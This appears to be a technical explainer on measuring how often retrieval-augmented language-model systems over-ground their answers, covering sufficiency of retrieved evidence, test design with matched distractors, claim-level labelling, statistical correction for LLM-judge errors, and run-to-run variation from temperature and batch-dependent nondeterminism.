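# Measuring how often language-model systems over-ground their answers: repeated runs, rewording and refusals

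## What over-grounding is and how a grounded system answers

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of text. Without other sources, it answers questions from what it learned in training, which may be out of date and will rarely include a particular company's internal rules. Many organisations therefore use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a collection of documents for each question and the model answers from what the search finds. An answer is grounded when material that the system retrieved, or that somebody supplied, supports it.

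A grounded system over-grounds when its document does not settle the question but it answers as though the document did. This failure is hard to measure because it is often inconsistent. The same question may get a proper refusal on one attempt and a confident, unsupported answer on the next.

### From question to citation

Suppose a subscription service's help desk uses an assistant that answers from its help pages. One page promises a refund on monthly plans within 14 days of payment. A customer asks whether the company refunds annual plans, which no page covers. The assistant should reply that the help pages don't cover this, and possibly offer to pass the question to a person. A run is one complete execution of the system on one wording of one question. On some runs the assistant gives that reply, but on others it says customers can get a refund on an annual plan within 14 days and cites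 the monthly page.

A search component first scores each passage in the collection by how closely it resembles the question. It may count shared words or compare numerical representations of what the texts mean. *Knowing When You Don't Know* (2023) describes the standard two-stage design, in which the search returns the few best-scoring passages and the language model then receives them with the question and writes an answer that cites them. In the help-desk case, the monthly page will score well because it is about plans and refunds. But "retrieval is not automatically grounding", as *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) puts it, and a page can closely resemble a question without containing the answer.

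A system may have a gate between the search and the customer, which is a check that decides whether the system should answer or decline. A crude gate is a threshold on the search score, and the monthly page would probably score high enough to pass. A gate can also be a fixed rule, such as requiring a passage that mentions annual plans, or a second model that judges whether the system should answer. Often it is only a one-sentence instruction to the model to decline when the documents don't contain enough to answer the question.

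The gate's effectiveness depends heavily on what it checks. *Granite Guardian* (2024), which describes a model built to check other models' work, separates context relevance (whether the passages bear on the question) from groundedness (whether the passages support the claims in the response). A relevance gate would let the monthly page through. A groundedness check on the finished draft is more likely to catch the error, because the draft contains a claim about annual plans that no passage supports. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, recommend checking whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question before the model writes anything.

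If the gate opens, the model drafts an answer, including the citations. It usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much, so two runs on identical input can produce different answers. The task in *GroUSE* (2024) requires the model to cite a reference for each statement and to say when the documents cannot answer the question.

A citation shows which passage the model attached to a claim, but that passage may not establish the claim. The source may lack support for the claim, as with the link to the monthly page, or it may contain support that the citation misses. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examined clinical claims for which models had to supply verbatim quotations. The quotations alone established 37.1 percent of claude-opus-5's claims. The figure rose to 85.1 percent after a second model searched the sections that claude-opus-5 had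 read and found the missing evidence there.

Newer systems often replace the single search with a loop. *Reasoning–Search–Augmented LLMs* (Poudel, Chapagain and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle as planning, querying, retrieving, integrating, verifying and stopping, where the evidence found so far guides the next step. In a loop, the gate is partly a decision about when to stop searching. An assistant that finds nothing on annual plans can search again, and each further search may return another page that is only nearly relevant.

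### What the word covers

"Over-grounding" has no settled meaning, and "grounding" itself has several. Lee, Joo and colleagues (2023) note in *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?* that roboticists use "grounding" to mean turning an instruction into commands a robot can carry out, while image researchers use it to mean linking a phrase to a region of a picture. In the study of conversation, it means what people do to make sure they understand one another. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) uses the word in this sense.

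Lee and colleagues propose a strict test for systems that answer from documents. A model truly grounds its response if the response uses all the necessary knowledge in the documents and adds none from elsewhere, including the model's training. The 14-day answer about annual plans fails this test, but so does any other answer that invents a claim or merely leaves out a relevant fact.

Some related terms come closer. *Knowing When You Don't Know* uses "overreliance" for a model's tendency to extract information from retrieved passages even when they are noisy or irrelevant. *ELOQ* (2024) studies "out-of-scope questions", where the retrieved document looks similar to the question but lacks the information to answer it. That describes the help-desk question exactly, but the term refers to the kind of question rather than the model's mistake.

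As a working definition, over-grounding is treating supplied material as sufficient support for an answer when it is not. Material is sufficient if the answer can be derived from it.

Other behaviours look much the same to the customer but need different fixes. The assistant might answer from memory, telling the customer that annual plans carry a 30-day refund when no document mentions 30 days. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested for this by asking about things missing from the knowledge base. The Gemini system answered in 53 of 54 such trials, OpenAI's in 12 and CustomGPT.ai's in 9. The study appears to be linked to CustomGPT.ai's vendor, so the ranking should be read with some caution, but the spread suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on how each system is set up. Answering from memory can also overlap with over-grounding. If a model recalls a 14-day rule from its training and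 then cites the monthly page for it, the answer meets the working definition because it presents the page as support, even though the rule came from memory.

Following a false document is a separate problem. Suppose the help desk did have a page on annual plans, but the page was wrong. An assistant that repeated it would have had sufficient evidence, because the answer can be derived from the page. The fault lies with whoever maintains the page, and a gate that tests sufficiency will not catch the error. Models readily follow false documents. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) placed a false sentence before simple factual questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 percent. Longer, more realistic documents also mislead models. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues,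 2025) found that GPT-4o answered 77.5 percent of yes-or-no health questions correctly with no document, 97.5 percent with a correct one and 64.5 percent with an incorrect one.

When the documents do not address the question, an assistant may refuse to go beyond them. Under the working definition, this refusal is the correct outcome, though one could reasonably call it over-grounding too, in the sense of sticking too closely to the documents. Refusing does have a drawback. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026) notes that a system with retrieval may do worse than the model alone when questions go beyond its knowledge base.

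Whether that is the right standard depends on the use. A general trivia assistant is less useful if it withholds facts the model learned well in training. Withholding does very little harm at a help desk, because a company's refund policy is private and can change next month, so the model's training can't establish what the current policy is.

### Four outcomes and two rates

Whether a run went well depends on what the system did and on what evidence it had.

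| | The system answers | The system declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Sufficient evidence** | Proper answer | Over-refusal |
| **Insufficient evidence** | Unsupported answer, including over-grounding | Proper refusal |

"Declines" has to cover more than a flat refusal. An assistant that explains the monthly rule and adds that it has found nothing on annual plans has declined the question the customer asked, and has done so helpfully. A proper answer may still be wrong, if the model misreads a page that contains the right information. That is a separate error and belongs to neither of the two rates that matter here:

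- **Over-grounding rate:** over-grounded runs, divided by all runs on questions with insufficient evidence.
- **Over-refusal rate:** declined runs, divided by all runs on questions with sufficient evidence.

Each rate has its own denominator because a pooled error rate changes with the mix of questions. Suppose a team tests 100 questions once each, 80 with sufficient evidence and 20 without. The system over-grounds on 10 of the 20 and declines 4 of the 80. Its over-grounding rate is 50 percent, its over-refusal rate is 5 percent, and its pooled error rate is 14 percent. If the team adds another 100 answerable questions and the system again declines 5 percent of them, the pooled error rate falls to 9.5 percent although the system has not changed. Reporting only the over-grounding rate would also mislead, since a system that declines every question scores zero. A stricter gate may improve that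 rate partly by making the system decline more often overall.

To fill in the table, a team needs an eval suite, which is a fixed set of test questions, each with its documents and expected outcome. Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues built a large one, *GaRAGe*, with 2,366 questions and more than 35,000 human-annotated passages. It tests whether models pick out the relevant passages and deflect questions when they should.

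Suites also differ in how teams use them. *ABDA-NL* (2026) runs the suite for its reasoning tool repeatedly and admits a language model only if every case passes in every repetition. That is a sensible bar for admission, but a pass-or-fail result doesn't show how often the annual-plan question goes wrong.

### Google's work on sufficient context

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a group mostly at Google, give the most careful definition of "sufficient" in *Sufficient Context*. A question Q and the supplied material C have sufficient context if and only if some answer A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C. "Plausible" means that A′ could be an answer to the question, so a question about a birthplace needs a location. Nobody has to know the true answer to apply the test, so a system can apply it while the customer waits. However, a document with a false answer also counts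 as sufficient.

Rashtchian and Juan, who worked on the same study, give the example of a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient to answer it, while one that explains what a 404 error is and why someone might see it is highly relevant but insufficient.

Joren and colleagues also treat a text as insufficient if the answer depends on a connection the text doesn't make. For example, a text that says only that Bob's mother was born in New York is insufficient for answering where Bob was born. The monthly page is likewise insufficient because nothing on it extends the 14-day rule to annual plans. If the page had promised refunds within 14 days without mentioning monthly plans, it would probably have been sufficient. Small differences in a page's wording can therefore change which denominator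 a question is counted in.

To apply the definition at scale, the group had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, label each pair. With one worked example in its instructions, the model agreed with human labels on 93 percent of 115 difficult cases, so the labels still contain some errors. In Musique, a widely used question set that is supposed to be answerable, the material was insufficient for 55.4 percent of the questions. A team that borrows a published suite and assumes its answerable questions come with sufficient evidence could get both rates badly wrong.

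The finding that drew most attention concerned declining. Adding retrieved material made models decline less:

| Model | Declined without retrieval | Declined with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

These figures are for 2024 models and are now out of date. They also count declines on both kinds of question. A model should stop declining when a search brings in the answer, so part of each fall is an improvement. Rashtchian and Juan report a more informative figure for Gemma, a smaller open model from Google. It answered 10.2 percent of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1 percent with insufficient context.

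A gate that blocks every question with insufficient context would also block some correct answers, because the leading models still answered 35 to 62 percent of these questions correctly. Sometimes the question had only two possible answers, and sometimes the model filled a gap from its training. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its confidence, and had the system decline to answer below a chosen threshold. Among the questions the models still answered, the share of correct answers then rose by 2 to 10 percent.

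That is a good result if the aim is correct answers, but less clearly so if the aim is supported ones. An assistant that guesses "yes, within 14 days" about annual plans will sometimes be right, even though the customer has no good reason to rely on its answer.

### Evidence from 2026

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how search affects whether models decline to answer, by separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Its suite has 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of these ask about things nobody knows yet, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. Others rest on a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay, or leave out something essential, such as whether "the capital of Georgia" refers to the country or the American state. The answerable questions are similar in length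 and subject, so a model cannot easily tell the two halves apart by style. The paper tested nine models on every question, with and without a tool that could search Wikipedia up to ten times per question.

On average, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, a gain of 13.3 percentage points. The share of unanswerable questions that the models properly declined fell from 54.7 to 47.7 percent, a loss of 7.0 points. Xie and colleagues also report these as relative changes, a gain of 24.0 percent and a loss of 12.8 percent.

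Much of the loss comes from Hermes3-3B, a small open model that dropped from 60.8 to 27.5 percent with search. The other eight models averaged 52.7 percent without search and 50.2 percent with it, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. Grading errors might explain some of this 2.5-point fall, since the model that graded the responses matched human annotators 84 percent of the time. The more robust finding may be that, with or without search, these models answered about half of the questions they should have declined.

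The content of the retrieved passages seems to have mattered more than whether the model searched at all. Xie and colleagues sorted the unanswerable questions by the passages that six of the models had retrieved for them. The models declined to answer 16 to 20 percent of the questions for which every passage seemed to support some answer, and 89 to 99 percent of those for which every passage indicated that there was no answer. The comparison isn't controlled, because the groups contained different questions. Still, it fits the help-desk case well, since almost every help page answers something and few companies publish a list of what their policies leave open.

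The questions in that study are unanswerable in themselves, however, whereas the annual-plan question has an answer that the documents happen to lack. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a small pilot closer to the annual-plan case, in which the reference material covers only some parts of a question. With no instruction to stay within the material, claude-haiku-4-5 made an unsupported claim on 140 of 196 uncovered parts (71 percent), and the smaller llama3.1:8b did so on 161 of 178 (90 percent). Some of those claims may have come from memory rather than from stretching the material, so the figures are best read as upper limits on over-grounding. Adding one sentence of instruction lowered the rates to zero and 6 percent, respectively. But it also made llama3.1:8b more likely to withhold answers that the material did support, and the model withheld an answer on 7 percent of the covered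 parts.

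## How to decide whether a single answer is over-grounded

To label a run, a team has to know whether the documents were sufficient, and it can settle that before the test by choosing them itself. It can label the answer only afterwards. Whether a person or a program does the labelling, there will be mistakes, and the team has to allow for them.

### Cases with a known right outcome

The most dependable way to know what the system should do is to keep the question fixed and change only the documents. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, used this design to train a model to decline, and it works equally well for testing. They prepared three sets of documents for each question: documents that support the correct answer, the same documents plus distractors (documents that relate to the question but don't support the correct answer),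 and the distractors alone. The model should answer whenever it has the supporting documents and decline when it has only distractors.

For the help desk, a team could write a test page that gives annual plans a 30-day refund window. The question about annual plans then yields these cases, the last of which is an addition to Li and colleagues' three:

| Documents supplied | Right outcome |
|---|---|
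| Annual-plan page | Answer "30 days" |
| Annual-plan page and monthly-plan page | Answer "30 days" |
| Monthly-plan page | Decline |
| Annual-plan page without its refund sentence | Decline |

Because the question never changes, its style or subject can't explain why the system answers in one case and declines in another. The same set can be used to measure both rates, since the upper rows can reveal over-refusal and the lower rows over-grounding. The row with both pages helps catch a gate that declines whenever documents seem to disagree.

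The two refund windows should differ. If the assistant says 14 days when it has only the monthly page, it almost certainly took the figure from that page. If it says 30 days, a copy of the test page has probably leaked into the system. This check doesn't work with public facts, because the model may already know them. When Li and colleagues only instructed an untrained model to decline questions without support, it still answered 7 to 17 percent of the unsupported questions in three sets that require several steps of reasoning. It answered 99.6 percent of them in a set of simple trivia questions, where a remembered answer is most likely.

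Distractors have to match the question. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in several ways and tested it on 863 questions with and without support. It answered every unsupported question after training on answerable cases only, and none after training that included matched distractors. When the distractors in training came from other questions, it still answered 66.6 percent of the matched cases, so it had mostly learned to decline when the documents were plainly off the subject. A suite that pairs the annual-plan question with a page about resetting passwords would test little more than whether a system declines when the page is plainly irrelevant.

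Even a good set of distractors doesn't test how a model handles partial evidence. The model that declined every question with no support answered 83.1 percent of the questions that had one supporting document but lacked the rest of the chain. At the help desk, this would be like supplying a page that says annual plans follow the refund terms in the billing policy, but not the policy itself. The percentage comes from a small, specially trained model and won't carry over to other systems. Still, partial evidence is clearly a harder test than absent evidence, and a suite should include both.

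Near misses need to be made carefully. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite passages so that they no longer supported the answer but still read naturally. One question asks whether carpoolers or transit riders were the larger group of Dallas commuters in 2009, and the passage gives figures only for 2015. A separate model checked the rewritten passages, followed by human annotators, who agreed with one another more than 98 percent of the time. A team should check its own near misses in a similar way, because deleting one sentence may leave the fact in another passage or leave enough for a reader to work it out. The supported versions need checking too, because many supposedly answerable Musique questions turned out to lack sufficient material.

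The alternative is to use real search results unaltered and have people label them. Sorodoc and colleagues did this for every passage in their suite, and the models they tested declined in at most 31 percent of the cases with no relevant passage. Unaltered results are closer to what a live system receives. But without a matched version of each question, it is harder to tell what made the system answer.

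### From claims to a verdict

When a case has insufficient evidence, the easiest thing to label is whether the system declined to answer. Li and colleagues looked for fixed wording, and Ming and colleagues also accepted a list of phrases close in meaning to "unknown". Matching phrases works when the instructions specify how to word a refusal. A help-desk assistant can decline in many ways, and it may decline and answer in the same reply, so a team needs to look at the individual claims in the reply.

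Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, describe a procedure in which a language model splits the answer into claims that each state one fact. For each claim, the model reads the retrieved passages, chooses the label "supported", "refuted" or "unverifiable", names the most relevant passage and gives a one-sentence reason. A person can then check the label quickly against the named passage.

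Suppose the assistant has only the monthly page, which also explains how refunds work in general, and replies: "Yes, you can get a refund on your annual plan within 14 days of payment. We return the money to the card you paid with, and you can request it from your account page."

| Claim | What the monthly page contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The company refunds annual plans | Monthly plans only | Unverifiable |
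| The window is 14 days from payment | 14 days, for monthly plans | Unverifiable |
| The money goes back to the card | The same fact | Supported |
| The customer can request it from the account page | The same fact | Supported |

The team now needs a rule that turns four labels into one verdict. If the reply passes whenever at least half its claims have support, this one passes, although both claims that answer the customer's question lack it. If a single unsupported claim is enough to fail a reply, the rule catches this one but also fails a proper refusal that contains one stray remark. A better rule looks only at the claims that answer the question:

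- If no claim answers the question, the system declined.
- If the passages support every claim that answers it, the answer is supported.
- If any such claim lacks support and the reply presents the documents as its source, the answer is over-grounded.
- If any such claim lacks support but the reply doesn't rest on the documents, the answer is unsupported for another reason, and the team counts it separately.

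Teams should write down how they will score hedged replies before the test starts. "Annual plans probably have the same 14-day window" should count as over-grounded, because it doesn't tell the customer that the page covers only monthly plans. A reply that does tell the customer this and then offers a guess is arguably qualified properly, though some teams could reasonably score these replies differently.

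The rule treats "unverifiable" claims as unsupported. Masimov and colleagues' system was less strict and acted only on refuted claims. That makes sense when the aim is to find statements that contradict a medical guideline, but an over-grounded answer seldom contradicts its document. The monthly page doesn't mention annual plans, so a checker that flags only contradictions would find nothing wrong with the reply above.

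### Why a faithfulness score misleads

Many teams report a faithfulness score from an evaluation tool instead of judging whether each answer is over-grounded. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that this score can be high even when the model is given no documents. They put 250 biomedical questions to GPT-4o-mini, using five search methods and, for comparison, no documents. The same model then scored the answers through a tool named DeepEval. On a scale from 0 to 1, average faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 with documents. Without documents it was 0.978, the highest figure in the study.

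Bal and Puhan describe faithfulness as support for every claim, but the tool computes it by looking for claims that contradict the documents. They say this explains the score of 0.978 without documents, since the answers had nothing to contradict. Answer relevancy, which measures how directly a reply addresses the question, was 0.287 without documents and between 0.658 and 0.701 with them. Bal and Puhan advise reading the two scores together because the problem was visible only in the relevancy score.

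Following that advice will detect a system that has no documents, but it probably won't detect over-grounding. The 14-day reply directly addresses the customer's question and contradicts nothing on the monthly page, so it could score well on both measures. A tool that counts supported claims instead of contradictions would work better, though if it averaged over claims, it would still give that reply 0.5. Neither kind of score shows whether the system should have answered at all. The team knows that only from how it built the case.

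### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The judge may be a person, a classifier or a language model, and each will miss some over-grounded answers and wrongly flag some others. Sensitivity is the share of over-grounded answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of all other answers that it passes. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 misses 10 percent of over-grounded answers and wrongly flags 3 percent of the rest.

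The observed rate therefore mixes correct flags with false ones:

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for a language model acting as a judge. The formula works only if the judge does better than chance, which makes the denominator positive.

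If the judge above flags 8 percent of answers, the corrected rate is (0.08 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.87, or about 5.7 percent. Out of 1,000 answers, about 57 are over-grounded, and the judge flags 52 of them. It also flags 28 of the other 943, for a total of 80.

The distortion is worse when the failure is rare. At a true rate of 1 percent, 10 of 1,000 answers are over-grounded. The judge flags 9 of them along with about 30 others, so the observed rate is about 3.9 percent and more than three-quarters of the flags are false. A team that brought its true rate down from 5.7 to 1 percent would see the observed rate fall from 8 to 3.9 percent. It would think it had roughly halved a problem that it had cut by more than four-fifths. (False flags also pile up when a team runs each question many times.)

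*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a more extreme case. At a true rate of 0.1 percent, a judge that wrongly flags one acceptable item in a thousand produces about as many false flags as correct ones.

A judge can also make a system look better than it is. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) calculate the true failure rate at which the judge's bias changes direction. For the judge above, that rate is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.10), or about 23 percent. The judge overstates the failure rate when the true rate is lower than this and understates it when the true rate is higher. Given the rates in the studies above, the true rate for cases with insufficient evidence can easily fall on either side.

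When the observed rate is below the judge's false-flag rate, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to a judge with a specificity of 0.968, sets such results to zero. Zero then means only that the judge raised no more flags than its mistakes alone would produce. A judge that flags nothing can be even less informative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of live transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns and flagged nothing in one set of conversations. No correction can recover a true rate from that result, so people have to label some of the conversations.

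*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a judge is good enough. If 5 percent of answers are over-grounded, a judge that passes every answer is right 95 percent of the time but has a sensitivity of zero. Youden's J, the denominator of the correction, is a better summary. It equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for that judge and 0.87 for the one in the example.

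### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Nobody knows a judge's true sensitivity and specificity. A team has to estimate them from a calibration sample, a set of answers that people have labelled and the judge has labelled too. Suppose the sample has 100 over-grounded answers, of which the judge flags 90, and 100 others, of which it passes 97. The judge then flags 80 of 1,000 new answers, each to a different question. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected rate:

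variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + θ² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate, θ the corrected rate, n the number of new answers, se the sensitivity and sp the specificity. The calibration sample contains m₁ over-grounded answers and m₀ other answers. The three terms in the brackets come from the new answers, the estimate of specificity and the estimate of sensitivity.

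In this example, the estimate is 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.6 to 9.9 percent. Lee and colleagues recommend an adjusted interval that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which helps when samples are small. The adjusted interval here is about 0.1 to 9.4 percent. Because its lower end is close to zero, an observed rate of 8 percent is compatible with a system that almost never over-grounds.

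About 77 percent of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, which is based on only three false flags. The new answers contribute 22 percent and sensitivity 1 percent. Judging more new answers therefore wouldn't help much, since even an unlimited number would narrow the margin only from 4.1 to 3.6 points.

Changing the mix of answers that people label helps more. With 180 acceptable answers and 20 over-grounded ones in the calibration sample, and the same measured error rates, the margin would be 3.4 points for the same 200 labels. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind as a pilot, then using the results to divide the remaining labels between the two kinds. Matched cases make this easier because the ones without evidence supply over-grounded answers, which are otherwise scarce. The answers of each kind should still resemble those in the real test, because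 the judge's sensitivity will be overestimated if every over-grounded answer in the sample is blatant.

With few labelled answers, a comparison of two rates can be too imprecise to show which is higher. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 labelled answers to correct each of two rates, and the interval for their difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points.

Borrowing the judge's error rates from another system is also risky. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one judge, Mistral Large, grade two models' answers to the same biology questions. Youden's J was 0.38 for the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for those from Gemma 3 12B. At 0.09, the correction multiplies any error in the observed rate by about 11. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, sharing error rates between models made the better model appear to be the worse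 one, with an interval that excluded the true value. A team should therefore label answers from the system it is testing, and label some again after it changes the gate.

### The correction applied to Google's AI Overviews

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) applied this correction to AI Overviews, the widely used generated answers that Google shows above its search results. In September 2026 they submitted 3,611 health questions and collected the overviews, which contained 12,175 statements that they could check against a cited page. HallOumi, an open classifier, classified 47.1 percent of these statements as supported by the cited pages.

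Two people then labelled 100 statements by hand, and HallOumi's labels matched theirs on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the person found support that HallOumi had missed. HallOumi correctly classified 51 of the 67 supported statements, a sensitivity of 76.1 percent, and 30 of the 33 unsupported ones, a specificity of 90.9 percent. Sensitivity refers to supported statements here because the study estimates a support rate. Correcting for these errors raises the support rate from 47.1 percent to (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1), or 56.7 percent, and lowers the unsupported share from 52.9 to 43.3 percent.

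The interval around the raw rate ran from 46.1 to 48.2 percent. After the correction it ran from 45.3 to 68.6 percent, about eleven times as wide, because the correction to thousands of machine labels relied on 100 human ones. The two people who provided the human labels worked on different statements, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed.

Two labelling rules also push the rate in opposite directions. HallOumi read each page in overlapping windows and passed a sentence if any one window supported it, so a sentence that needed evidence from two pages could fail. A statement, usually a paragraph or a bullet point, passed if at least half of its factual sentences did, which is the lenient rule under which the help-desk reply would pass. The correction accounts for these rules only to the extent that the two human labellers applied a better standard.

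In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages. Agnoli and colleagues can't tell whether the model overstated what a page said, answered from memory or found its citations after writing the answer, but the answer counts as over-grounded in each case.

The group also graded the overviews against criteria that physicians had written, and the grades had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well the citations supported the text. Checking whether the answers were true would therefore not have been a substitute for checking the citations.

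### What repeating the judge fixes

A language model acting as judge can give different verdicts on the same answer, so an obvious remedy is to ask it several times. Masimov and colleagues' study shows how much a single pass can miss. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory, and a cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked the claims against passages from European guidelines. The researchers did this three times with each of four search set-ups. They then reviewed every claim the checker had refuted on its first pass, and a practising internist confirmed 59 distinct errors.

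A single run found 36 to 41 percent of the confirmed errors, depending on the search set-up, and three runs together found 71 to 80 percent. Only about 12 percent of the errors a set-up caught appeared in all three runs.

However, these figures depend on the answers as well as the judge, because each run began with a new answer, which may not have contained the error. The 59 errors also exclude any that no run flagged, so the figures overstate the share of errors the detector catches. The study is good evidence that one pass through the whole process misses many errors, but it doesn't show how much a team would gain by judging the same answer three times.

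Combining runs also increases the number of false flags. Of the 606 flags the group reviewed, 284 marked genuine errors and 235 were the checker's mistakes. The rest marked claims that matched another medical source or a different edition of a guideline. Only 45 to 51 percent of flags were genuine, depending on the search set-up.

The rule for combining repeated verdicts can greatly change the measured rate of over-grounding. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 labels each answer three times, and its mistakes are independent. If one flag is enough to count an answer as over-grounded, sensitivity rises to 0.999 but specificity drops to 0.913, and a true rate of 1 percent is measured as 9.6 percent. If the majority verdict decides, sensitivity is 0.972, specificity is 0.997, and the measured rate is 1.2 percent.

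A majority vote would nearly solve the problem if a judge's mistakes were independent, but many aren't. A judge that reads "refunds within 14 days" as covering every plan will probably do so each time, and if it makes the same mistake all three times, the observed rate stays at 3.9 percent. Switching models doesn't reliably help either. When Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 recheck the 235 mistaken flags, it also refuted 113 of the claims.

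Disagreement between judges is still useful for deciding what people should read. The internist reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted, without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the 11 claims that GPT-5.4 had disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of the 89 it had accepted. A team that sends disputed answers to people first will find more errors per hour, but it can't use those answers as the calibration sample without reweighting, because they are harder than the rest. In this review 5 of the 100 claims were wrong, but the estimated error rate was 3.2 percent after Masimov and colleagues weighted the two groups by how common they were.

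## Why the same question fails on some runs and not on others

Random token choice is one reason the help-desk assistant declines the annual-plan question on one run and gives the 14-day answer on the next. Even with the randomness turned off, rounding errors on a shared server can change the text. A system that plans its own searches may also read different pages each time.

### How temperature changes the odds

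Before it picks a token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here p_i is the probability of token i, z_i is its logit, T is the temperature, and the sum covers every token. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 widens the gaps between them, which makes the most likely token even more likely. A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps and raises the probability of unlikely tokens. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software uses greedy decoding for that setting.

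Suppose the assistant has only the monthly page, and its whole reply depends on the first word. "Yes" leads to the 14-day answer, while "Our" leads to "Our help pages don't cover annual plans." If no other token has a real chance, the formula reduces to a rule about the odds of "Yes":

odds at temperature T = (odds at T = 1)^(1/T)

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.30 at T = 1, its odds are 3 to 7. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the odds become 9 to 49 and the probability 9/58, or about 0.155. The table also shows the reverse case, where "Yes" has a probability of 0.70 at T = 1.

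| Temperature | "Yes" has 0.30 at T = 1 | "Yes" has 0.70 at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.362 | 0.638 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| 0.7 | 0.230 | 0.770 |
| 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.845 |
| 0.2 | 0.014 | 0.986 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 1 |

A greedy test can therefore understate or overstate the failure rate in deployment. Suppose the help desk runs at T = 1. On questions like the one in the middle column, customers would see the failure on 30 percent of runs, but a greedy test would give a rate of zero. On questions like the one in the right-hand column, they would see it on 70 percent of runs, and the greedy test would give 100 percent. A suite with equal numbers of both would have an overall rate of 50 percent either way, even though the greedy rate is wrong for every question.

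Real replies rarely depend on a single word. Suppose the assistant starts by declining properly but then reaches five points where, at T = 1, it has a 5 percent chance of adding an unsupported promise. If the points are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent, so small probabilities can add up over a long reply. At T = 0.5 the chance is about 1.4 percent. Under greedy decoding it is zero, so a greedy test can't find failures of this kind.

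### Why temperature 0 is not fully repeatable

On most hosted models, the same prompt can produce different text on different runs even with greedy decoding, which involves no random choice. This happens because computers keep a limited number of digits and round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's logits come from an enormous number of sums, so adding in a different order can change their last digits.

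Horace He found that the variation comes from changes in the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server handles together. People often blame the unpredictable order in which a graphics chip's many cores can finish their work, but he found that the routines that compute the logits add in a fixed order as long as the batch stays the same. When the batch grows or shrinks, the routines divide up the sums differently. A customer can't know how many other people are using the server at that moment, so the variation looks random from outside. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which covers randomness in AI agents, gives the same explanation.

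To see how much answers vary between runs, Horace He asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 giving it as "New York City".

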